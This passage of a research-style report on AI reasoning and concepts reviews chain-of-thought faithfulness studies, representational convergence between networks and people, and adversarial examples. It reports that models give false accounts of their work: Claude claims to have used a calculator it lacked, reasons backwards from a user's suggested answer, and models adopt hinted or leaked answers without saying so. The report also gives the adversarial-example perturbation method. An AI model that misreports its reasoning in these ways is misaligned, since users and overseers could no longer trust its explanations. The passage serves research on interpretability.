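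The example shows that a model can give a false account of its own computation, but it is limited evidence about chains of thought because Claude gave its explanation after the answer. If Claude had written out the column sum first, the written 15 and the carried 1 could have helped produce the 95. The tracing method is also limited, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces capture only a small part of what the network does.

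Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a stranger procedure in three small open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent a number *a* as a point on a kind of spiral, which combines a straight line with four circles. Its coordinates are

*a*, and *cos(2πa/T)* and *sin(2πa/T)* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Position along the line represents the number's size. On each circle, counting up by *T* makes one full turn, so numbers with the same last digit sit at the same point on the circle for 10, and the circle for 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

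The models add two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle for 10, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On the circle for 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is the position of 95. A rule from school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the combined angle:

*cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y*

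People do something similar when they work out that nine hours after 6 o'clock is 3 o'clock, but hardly anyone adds 36 and 59 this way.

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that parts of layers 9 to 14 copy the two spirals to the place where the answer will appear. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a spiral for the sum, and later layers read off the answer. To test whether the model uses the spiral, they moved a number's spiral coordinates from one sum into another, using activation patching as in the hairpin experiments. This pushed the model towards the first sum's answer almost as strongly as patching in the full representation (7.2 against 8.3 on their scale). A spiral fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

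The spiral is only part of how these models represent numbers. It worked less well for integer division and for multiplying by 1.5, and Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described the arithmetic of such models as a collection of rules of thumb. The spiral may be related to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, since the line could provide the rough size and the circle for 10 the last digit. But this is a guess, because the two teams used different models and tools. In both cases, a person can easily recognise the concepts, such as size, last digit and evenness, but the way the model combines them is unfamiliar.

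### When the reasoning follows the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced calculations in which Claude wrote its reasoning first. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that it worked out the square root of 64, as it had written. Claude could not compute the cosine of 23,423, but in one run it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of any calculation.

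In another run, the user asked for five times this cosine and said they had got 4 by hand. Claude worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 and reporting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the team changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. In the square root problem, by contrast, Claude reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

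Tracing is slow, so larger studies use a simpler test. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. In their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models rely on hints more, the models still mentioned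 them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. He asked 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to that answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought relied openly on the hint. The rates ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an overall rate of 69.7%. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful than smaller ones, but the kind of hint made a big difference:

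| What the hint told the model | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

(For the sixth hint, Young moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It rarely changed a model's choice, so he left it out of this comparison.)

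Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues reported, but this doesn't establish that models have become more faithful since 2025. To explain the gap, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The choice of judge can change the measured rate a great deal. A second method, which looked for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave Qwen3.5-27B a rate of 98.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 as judge gave it 68.3%. Differences between models within one study are therefore more informative than any single percentage. Several companies now show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which makes their newest models even harder to compare.

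Someone who reads only a model's final answer, and not its chain of thought, will usually not learn that a hint was involved. Young searched for words connected with each hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

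Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this kind of test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short text must leave out most of what a network computes. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The objection is fair for minor influences, but in these experiments the model would probably have given a different answer without the hint, so a reader who doesn't know about the hint has missed the main reason for the answer. Barez and colleagues similarly don't expect a chain of thought to record every computation, only the causes that were critical to the result.

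Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found models answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". The models gave a chain of thought for each answer, and at least one of those explanations must be wrong.

### When the answer depends on the text

Researchers can also edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to models' reasoning or reworded it. The models relied heavily on the text on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning, perhaps because they could do more of the problem without writing it down.

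Editing a model's written reasoning can give misleading evidence, since the model might just copy a number from the altered line. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, instead changed the model's internal activations in ways that should produce a particular new answer if the model was using its stated steps. On the same problems, editing the text gave a faithfulness rate of 88.2%, 11.4 percentage points higher than changing the activations did. The gap reached 20 points on the easiest problems.

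The evidence is mixed on whether models rely more on their written reasoning as problems get harder. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) presents task difficulty as one factor that decides whether the text matters, and some earlier studies found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do without it. But Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found the opposite in the smaller of their two models, Qwen3-1.7B. Its faithfulness fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step problems, while that of the larger Qwen3-4B stayed about level. A model that needs the text may still be too weak to follow its own steps.

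Later steps in a chain of thought may not affect the answer, even when early ones do. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. Two sentences in the same chain of thought can look equally reasonable even though only one of them affects the result.

Many researchers nonetheless treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and it flagged 21.7% as having methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. That figure may be too high, because a person who checked 100 of the papers disagreed with ten of those flags. The team checked papers in high-stakes fields more carefully and found the problem in 14 of 35 medical papers.

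### Reasoning that is hard to read, or has no words

If the reward depends only on the answer, it doesn't encourage models to keep their reasoning readable. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning was the main trigger for models switching between English and Chinese as they reasoned. On a standard set of maths problems, the models were more accurate when they could mix the languages than when they had to keep to one. People can still follow text like this if they read both languages.

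Other changes make a model's reasoning hard for anyone to understand. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes models trained on maths problems that reached high accuracy while their reasoning contained nonsensical tokens, especially when the training setup made their word choices more random. OpenAI's o3 became known for using ordinary words in odd ways. In the online discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant notes that "overshadow" appeared in o3's reasoning up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. Participants disagree about whether the strangest published examples are typical.

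Training a model only for correct answers doesn't always make its reasoning much harder to read. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), another model rated the readability of the reasoning. Training for correct answers alone produced the least readable text, but it scored only 2.1 points below the original model's, on a scale where one of the other training methods averaged 94.1. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a test that depends less on opinion, which cuts off a chain of thought before the answer and checks whether other models can predict where the reasoning was heading.

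Text that is hard to read may still be faithful. If o3 used "overshadow" with a consistent private meaning, and its answers depended on what it wrote, then its reasoning was more faithful than Claude's clear account of carrying the 1, though readers would have to work out what the word meant.

Models also reason a good deal without writing anything. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before it wrote a word, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Claude answered Sacramento. A person might well go through the same two steps. Alongside these steps, Claude also used a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

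Meaningless text can also help. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models learned to write a row of dots before the answer, and then solved problems they had previously failed. Each dot gave the network another round of computation. Models that other researchers trained on scrambled reasoning steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Some of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation and not from what the words mean. However, Lanham and colleagues found that extra computation alone did not seem to explain the benefit in the models they tested.

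Some researchers have designed models to do part of their reasoning without words. Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024, feeds a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input instead of first turning it into a word. The model returns to words to give its answer. In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced a language model that can run the same block of layers many times before it writes each word. A list of numbers can keep several options open at once, whereas a single word limits the model to one. But these steps leave no text for a person to read, so studying them requires the same tools that researchers use on AlphaFold.

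### Do hard problems cost models and people the same effort?

A more direct way to compare models with people is to give both the same problems. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote on seven kinds of reasoning task and how long people took. According to the summary in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the model wrote more on problems that took people longer, both within each kind of task and between kinds. The team found the same pattern in five other open-weight models. The newer paper reports a similar match for abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for a set of facts.

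Some critics saw no reason to infer from this match that people and models follow the same procedure. Others questioned whether the length of a chain of thought measures effort at all, since the text is often unfaithful. De Varda and colleagues answered that the match is an observation that needs explaining, and that the text's length can track difficulty even if the text is unfaithful.

Both sides can be right, because the finding is about behaviour, not steps. Some problems need more work than others under almost any method. Multiplying ten-digit numbers takes longer than multiplying two-digit numbers, whether a child does it on paper or a computer does it in binary. The match would be stronger evidence of shared steps if models and people also struggled with the same problems that are easy to solve by other methods.

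The match between models' effort and people's also has limits. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that giving models a larger or smaller reasoning budget did not change how close the match was, and notes that token count is only a rough measure of computation. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that people give up on some problems, while models keep writing.

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Kargupta and colleagues compared the reasoning habits in models' chains of thought with those in recordings of people thinking aloud. Both worked forward from one step to the next, but people more often broke a problem into nested parts and kept track of how well they were doing. The difference was largest on problems without a clear goal or method. Because the study compared what people said with what models wrote, it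 can't show whether the underlying computations differ in the same way.

### People also misreport their reasons

People's accounts of their own thinking are not always reliable either. In a 1977 paper, *Telling more than we can know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

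Barez and colleagues describe a close equivalent that Turpin and colleagues ran on language models in 2023. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions, even when it was wrong, and never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that when people don't know why they made a choice, they rely on common-sense theories about why someone would make it. They found that observers who guessed at the reasons tended to give the same ones as the people who had made the choice. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well, because it is what most people would guess if asked how someone had added 36 and 59.

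Models are quite human-like in this respect. People can reason well and still explain their reasoning badly, so a model's unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that its reasoning was poor. It is also unreasonable to demand a perfect account of a model's inner workings when no person could give one of their own. But the resemblance doesn't make models' explanations more accurate, or help someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer.

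Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard than people. In important matters, we can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but people often accept a chain of thought unchecked. Training can also teach a model, on purpose or by accident, to keep its written reasoning separate from its real aims, which they say doesn't normally happen to people. Finally, we are entitled to inspect a model's activations, but not a person's brain.

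The first of these reasons is a complaint about how people use chains of thought, and they could address it by checking more. The second overstates the difference, since people also learn which reasons sound acceptable in a job interview or a courtroom. The third is the most convincing because it means a faithful account is at least possible, although current tools provide one for only some prompts and leave much out even then.

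People can often correct for each other's mistaken explanations, such as a shopper's wrong account of why she chose a pair of stockings, because they have similar minds and long experience of how such reports go wrong. They have much less experience with networks that add by combining the sum's rough size with its last digit. A model's explanations also come largely from human writing, so when they are wrong, they may make the model seem more like us than it is.

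## Do machines come to share human concepts without being designed to?

Researchers found the concept of a number's last digit inside Claude and the concept of electric charge inside ESMFold, though nobody programmed either network to represent them. One explanation is that some ways of grouping things work better than others for predicting the world, so any system that predicts it well ends up with much the same groups as people. Another is that people chose these systems' data and, for language models, wrote most of it. To test either explanation, researchers need a way to compare two systems' concepts without first naming the concepts.

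### Measuring agreement about similarity

Researchers usually measure how far a machine shares human concepts by comparing which things people and the machine treat as similar. A brain and a neural network represent a robin in completely different forms, but we can still test whether each treats it as more like a sparrow than a hammer. The more two systems agree on such comparisons, the greater their representational alignment.

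Psychologists often measure this with an odd-one-out task, in which participants decide which two of three objects are most alike. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The choice depends on all three objects. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because the tomato and milk are both food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. Researchers can give a language model the same task or calculate similarities directly from a network's activations.

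Suppose a person and a model rate the similarity of five objects from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow | 9 | 7 |
| Robin and penguin | 6 | 8 |
| Sparrow and penguin | 5 | 6 |
| Hammer and saw | 8 | 9 |
| Robin and either tool | 2 | 2 |
| Sparrow or penguin and either tool | 1 | 1 |

Five objects make ten possible triplets, and the person and the model choose the same odd one out in nine of them. They differ only on the triplet of birds, where the person chooses the penguin and the model chooses the sparrow.

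A second measure, neighbour overlap, looks at which items each system places nearest to a given item. For each object, we list its *k* nearest neighbours according to each system and calculate

*overlap = (number of neighbours on both lists) / k*

and then average over the objects. With *k* = 1, the lists differ only for the robin, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. With *k* = 2, the score is a perfect 1, because both of the robin's lists now contain the sparrow and the penguin. The larger neighbourhood hides the disagreement.

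A third measure, representational similarity analysis, ranks all the pairs by similarity for each system and correlates the two rankings. Here the correlation is 0.96 over all ten pairs but 0.5 over the three pairs of birds. The same two systems can therefore seem almost identical or only loosely related depending on how fine a distinction we test, which explains much of the dispute about convergence.

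### A shared model of reality

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two sets of shadows cast by the same objects.

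Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. First, the more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Consider a network that learns which observations tend to occur together. At its best, it gives observations *a* and *b* the similarity

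*K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]*

plus a constant, where *P(a, b)* is the probability of seeing them together. If bananas and the colour yellow occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. Pairs of images then occur together as often as the matching pairs of sentences, so a network that learns from images and one that learns from text end up with the same similarities. Colour offers a real example. Huh and colleagues derived similarities between colours from image data and from language models, and both roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

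The main evidence comes from two comparisons. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more visual tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another. Huh and colleagues then gave Wikipedia images to image networks and the images' captions to language models. For each image-caption pair, they measured what share of its 10 nearest neighbours in one model was also among its 10 nearest in the other. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image networks. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with major differences.

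"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" lists several limits to its claim that AI models are converging on similar representations. Words and pictures can't always convey the same things: a sentence can't fully describe the experience of watching an eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". Researchers may also push AI towards human-like representations because they set out to imitate people. A system with a single narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structures, might do best with shortcuts that other systems don't share. AlphaFold's open-source relatives did arrive at similar internal tables, but they have too much in common to be a good test of the general claim.

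### Concepts that the world might favour

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is mainly about whether networks agree with one another. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a claim about human concepts in a 2021 blog post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He starts from the fact that most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. If we model a gas as a box of bouncing balls, small uncertainties about each ball's position and speed grow until nobody can predict where any ball will be. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so we need these to make predictions about the gas. Similarly, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but we need only its angle to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

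In symbols, a summary *S* of a nearby system is a good abstraction if

*P(far away | nearby system) = P(far away | S)*

which means that once we know the summary, the remaining details tell us nothing more about distant things. Wentworth's hypothesis has three parts: most physical systems have such short summaries, these summaries are the concepts people use, and a wide variety of other minds will learn roughly the same ones. He proposed to test the first two by simulating realistic systems in detail, calculating what information matters at a distance, and checking whether it corresponds to objects that people recognise. To test the third, he would train various networks in simulated worlds whose abstractions are already known.

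Huh and colleagues expect measured similarity between networks to rise as the networks improve, even if they converge on something no person has thought of. Wentworth, by contrast, expects the networks' concepts to include human ones such as trees and cars. He doesn't expect every mind to use every natural concept, since people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. But he expects these concepts to be distinct from one another, so two people's concepts of snow can't differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

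In the discussion below *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader challenged the hypothesis by pointing out that people have nearly identical brains, yet different cultures and academic fields divide up the same subject differently. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators track a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars, and Western anthropologists struggled to understand what this island was for. Another reader thought the hypothesis more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts as well as on the thing it describes. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's programme, gives proofs of several of the programme's theoretical results but criticises its progress and methods. The hypothesis seems most plausible for physical objects and least plausible for concepts that depend on human needs.

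### Re-testing the convergence

Several teams have since re-examined the evidence for Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger networks can seem more alike than they are. Measures that compare all the items at once give even unrelated networks a positive score when each representation contains many numbers relative to the number of items tested. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers get more chances of a high score.

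To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images and calculated the scores again, many times over. They found the threshold *τ* that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score *s*:

*corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)*

with anything below the threshold counted as zero. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. After this correction, the trend for measures of overall structure largely disappeared. The correlation between one such measure, called centered kernel alignment, and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree about which items are close together, but not about how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis,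 after Plato's student.

The result for overall structure is still disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match across layers, so networks may be converging globally after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

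*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious problem, which also affects neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions. A collection that small may contain only two cars, so an image network and a language model will both match one to the other. With millions of pairs, the image network may reasonably match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model just as reasonably matches its caption to one about a different car of the same make.

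Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the test with larger collections. With *k* = 10, neighbour overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still far above chance, but the two networks share less than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of image networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of one million and 15 million, so the larger number of items doesn't by itself explain the fall. When the team let *k* grow with the collection so that it always covered 1% of the items, about the same share as ten neighbours out of 1,024, the overlap between images and text stayed steady. On this reading, the local agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction concerns broad categories, like the perfect score with *k* = 2 in the example of birds and tools.

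Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original small collection to see whether better models still align more closely with image networks. The newer models did not continue the earlier trend when the team measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly held for two older measures of language skill. Longer captions improved alignment, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Language models and image networks seem to organise fine details differently, and more description doesn't remove the difference.

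Some of the similarity between networks may have little to do with learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 on centered kernel alignment, a measure of how similar networks' internal representations are, while trained ones scored 0.612. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. A high score can therefore reflect a shared design, and models that represent a problem similarly may still reason about it differently.

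Researchers disagree widely about convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what networks are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarities may partly be spurious correlations, and that we need to know how a network uses a representation before we can say what it stands for. For example, two networks might both group tomatoes with strawberries, one because they are red and the other because they are fruit. After the re-tests, there is still good evidence that networks share broad categories across images and text, but little evidence that they share a detailed picture of the world.

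### Giving people and models the same objects

Agreement between networks doesn't show that they agree with people. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared two models with people on the odd-one-out task, using 1,854 everyday objects. GPT-3.5 worked from written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 worked from photographs. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the team tested a sample, collecting 4.7 million judgments from each model and comparing them with a similar number that people had already made online.

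For people and for each model, Du and colleagues then looked for a short list of numbers per object that would best predict the choices. All the numbers are zero or more, and most are close to zero, which makes each one easier to name. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the lists for three objects, the predicted chance of choosing *x* and *y* as the most similar pair is

*P(x and y) = e^(x·y) / (e^(x·y) + e^(x·z) + e^(y·z))*

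If the three pairs score 2, 1 and 0, for example, the predicted chances are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Du and colleagues kept 66 numbers for each object and used them to predict new choices. The predictions were correct 64.1% of the time for people, 63.4% for Gemini and 56.7% for GPT-3.5. Guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time. These results show that each system's choices follow a stable pattern, but they don't show whether the patterns match.

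People and both models had dimensions that seem to represent animals, food, electronics and transport, which is evidence of a match. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and spheres. The models had dimensions that people did not have for narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues note that people know what a vegetable is and may treat vegetables as part of food in this task. The models' dimensions also corresponded well with activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces.

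How human-like a model seems depends partly on whether researchers look at its answers or its internal representations. For 48 of the objects, Du and colleagues compared similarities based on human judgments with those from Qwen2-VL, an open model that handles images. The correlation was 0.70 for the model's odd-one-out choices and 0.42 for its internal representations. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. An earlier study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), found that the type of question also mattered. A language model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in the similarities people showed on the same task, but its direct ratings of pairs accounted for only 14%. People's answers gave much the same similarities with either type of question.

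People don't fully agree with each other on this task either. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of a Llama 3 model to predict people's choices, and estimated that disagreement between people limits any such prediction to about 68% accuracy. The predictions fell short of this limit.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested broad and fine structure separately. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a much more typical bird than a bat. The team took representations of these items from more than 40 language models and sorted them into clusters with a standard algorithm. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories,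 with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

The match was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. The models resemble the one in the example of birds and tools, which separates the two groups correctly but differs from people in which birds it groups together.

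Shani and colleagues explain this as a difference in goals. They score a set of categories by adding the number of bits needed to identify an item's category to the average spread of the items within each category. If the five objects in the example are split into three birds and two tools, identifying an object's category takes about 0.97 bits. A lower total means a more compact system, and the models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories. Shani and colleagues suspect that people accept less compact categories because they are more useful for flexible reasoning. But the comparison favours the models, because the clustering algorithm minimises the same spread that raises the score.

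The finding about typicality also has limits. A model might answer correctly that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, even if the distances between its representations don't reflect this. Du and colleagues' figures for Qwen2-VL show that a model's answers may not match its activations. Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to the representations. Their results are good evidence about the geometry inside open models, but weaker evidence about how the strongest models would judge typicality.

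Neither study shows whether the shared categories come from the world or from human language. Simple methods from the early 2010s, which learn only from which words appear near each other, recovered the human categories about as well as recent language models did. The people who wrote the text had already sorted things into categories such as birds and furniture. AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, which is better evidence that a task can lead people and machines to the same concepts independently.

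### Patterns that people cannot see

Image networks also rely on patterns that people don't notice. The clearest sign of this is the adversarial example, an image with a tiny change that makes a network misclassify it. In a well-known case from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to a person. The network's answer changed from "panda", with 58% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99%. To find such a change, they calculated how the network's error would respond to each pixel and moved every pixel a small step in the direction that increased it:

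*new image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)*

where *ε* is the size of the step. Tiny steps can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose that a network's score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values and that the weights are about 0.01 in size. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction changes the score by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 15.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues challenged many researchers' view that these mistakes were a defect in the networks. They altered ordinary pictures, invisibly to people, so that a trained network would assign each one to the wrong class, and then relabelled each picture with that class. A person would see, say, a normal picture of a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures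 with correct labels.

The new network learned something useful from the invisible changes. On a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it was right 63% of the time when the wrong labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every picture in a class received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible dog would lead it to the wrong answer. It was still right 44% of the time. The invisible patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary pictures, where they help to predict what the picture shows.

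These patterns come close to this report's definition of a concept, since they group cases together and help with new ones. In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether they are real features of the world that people can't perceive, or artefacts of the way networks process images. Lens flare is an artefact of this sort. It can help us work out where the sun was when someone took a photograph, but the camera produces it, and an astronomer would be wrong to study it as an object in the sky. If the patterns are artefacts, they may still be useful, but we would need to know how the network produces them before drawing conclusions about the world. If they are real features, a scientist who dismissed them as errors could miss a discovery. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows that the patterns predict the labels, but it can't establish whether they are real features or artefacts.

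### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network may also fail to learn a concept that people consider central to a subject. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. People explain these orbits with Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between two bodies as

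*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. A network that already represented solar systems in Newton's terms should have done this well, but this one did badly. The team then used a program to search for formulas that fit the predicted forces. The formulas it found made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seems to have learned rules of thumb that work for predicting orbits but for little else.

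Accurate predictions of orbits don't require a concept of force. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Newton added a law that also covers falling apples and the tides, and the network lacked this kind of reusable law. However, its only task was to predict orbits, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that learn many different tasks. The experiment is strong evidence that good predictions don't guarantee human concepts, but weaker evidence about what a more general system would learn.

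### Will larger models close the gap?

Some people expect the remaining differences between human and machine concepts to disappear as models grow, a view Hewitt and colleagues call automatic convergence. Its supporters point out that a few years ago language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, while today they write good poetry, code and emails. They argue that the overlap seems to have grown quickly, so further growth should eventually make it complete.

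Hewitt and colleagues expect machine concepts to become less like human ones. They think adversarial examples will probably continue to exist, and people still can't explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes changes a model's response completely. Their main argument is that the gap should widen once machines outperform people, as AlphaFold and AlphaGo do, because those machines do things that no person knows how to do. The gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were still catching up.

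Superhuman results make it more likely that a machine has concepts that are new to people, but they don't prove it. A machine can also outperform people by using familiar concepts faster, or by combining more of them at once. For example, the concepts that researchers have identified so far in AlphaFold's relatives are familiar to biochemists.

A larger gap in the argument for automatic convergence is that Huh and colleagues' reasons concern networks that become larger and learn more tasks, and people are doing neither at anything like the same rate. Even if all large networks arrived at the same representation, it could contain many concepts that no person has. One reader of Wentworth's post made a similar point with the number zero, which some ancient cultures lacked. A future AI system might discover an equally natural concept that people haven't thought of yet. But people eventually learned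 to use zero, so they may also learn concepts that only machines have today.

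## How much conceptual overlap does understanding a machine require?

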